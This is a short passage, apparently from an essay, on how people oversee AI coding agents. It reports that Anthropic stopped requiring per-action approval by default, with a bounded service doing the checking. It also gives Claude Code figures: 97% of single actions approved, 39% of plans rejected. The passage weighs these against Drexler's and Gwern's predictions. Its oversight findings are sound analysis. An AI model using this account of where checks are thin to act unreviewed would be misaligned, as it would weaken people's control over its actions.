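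In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team subscriptions so that users no longer have to approve each action. Among its business customers, those who had already switched submitted about 25% more finished code changes, though people who switch early may be the heaviest users. Gwern predicted this change, but a bounded service now does the checking, much as in Drexler's design.

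People keep more control over plans than over single actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This fits Drexler's expectation that people will delegate quick decisions and keep the slower, more important ones. However, a coding plan covers a few hours of work, and the person reading it usually knows the subject well enough to spot its mistakes.
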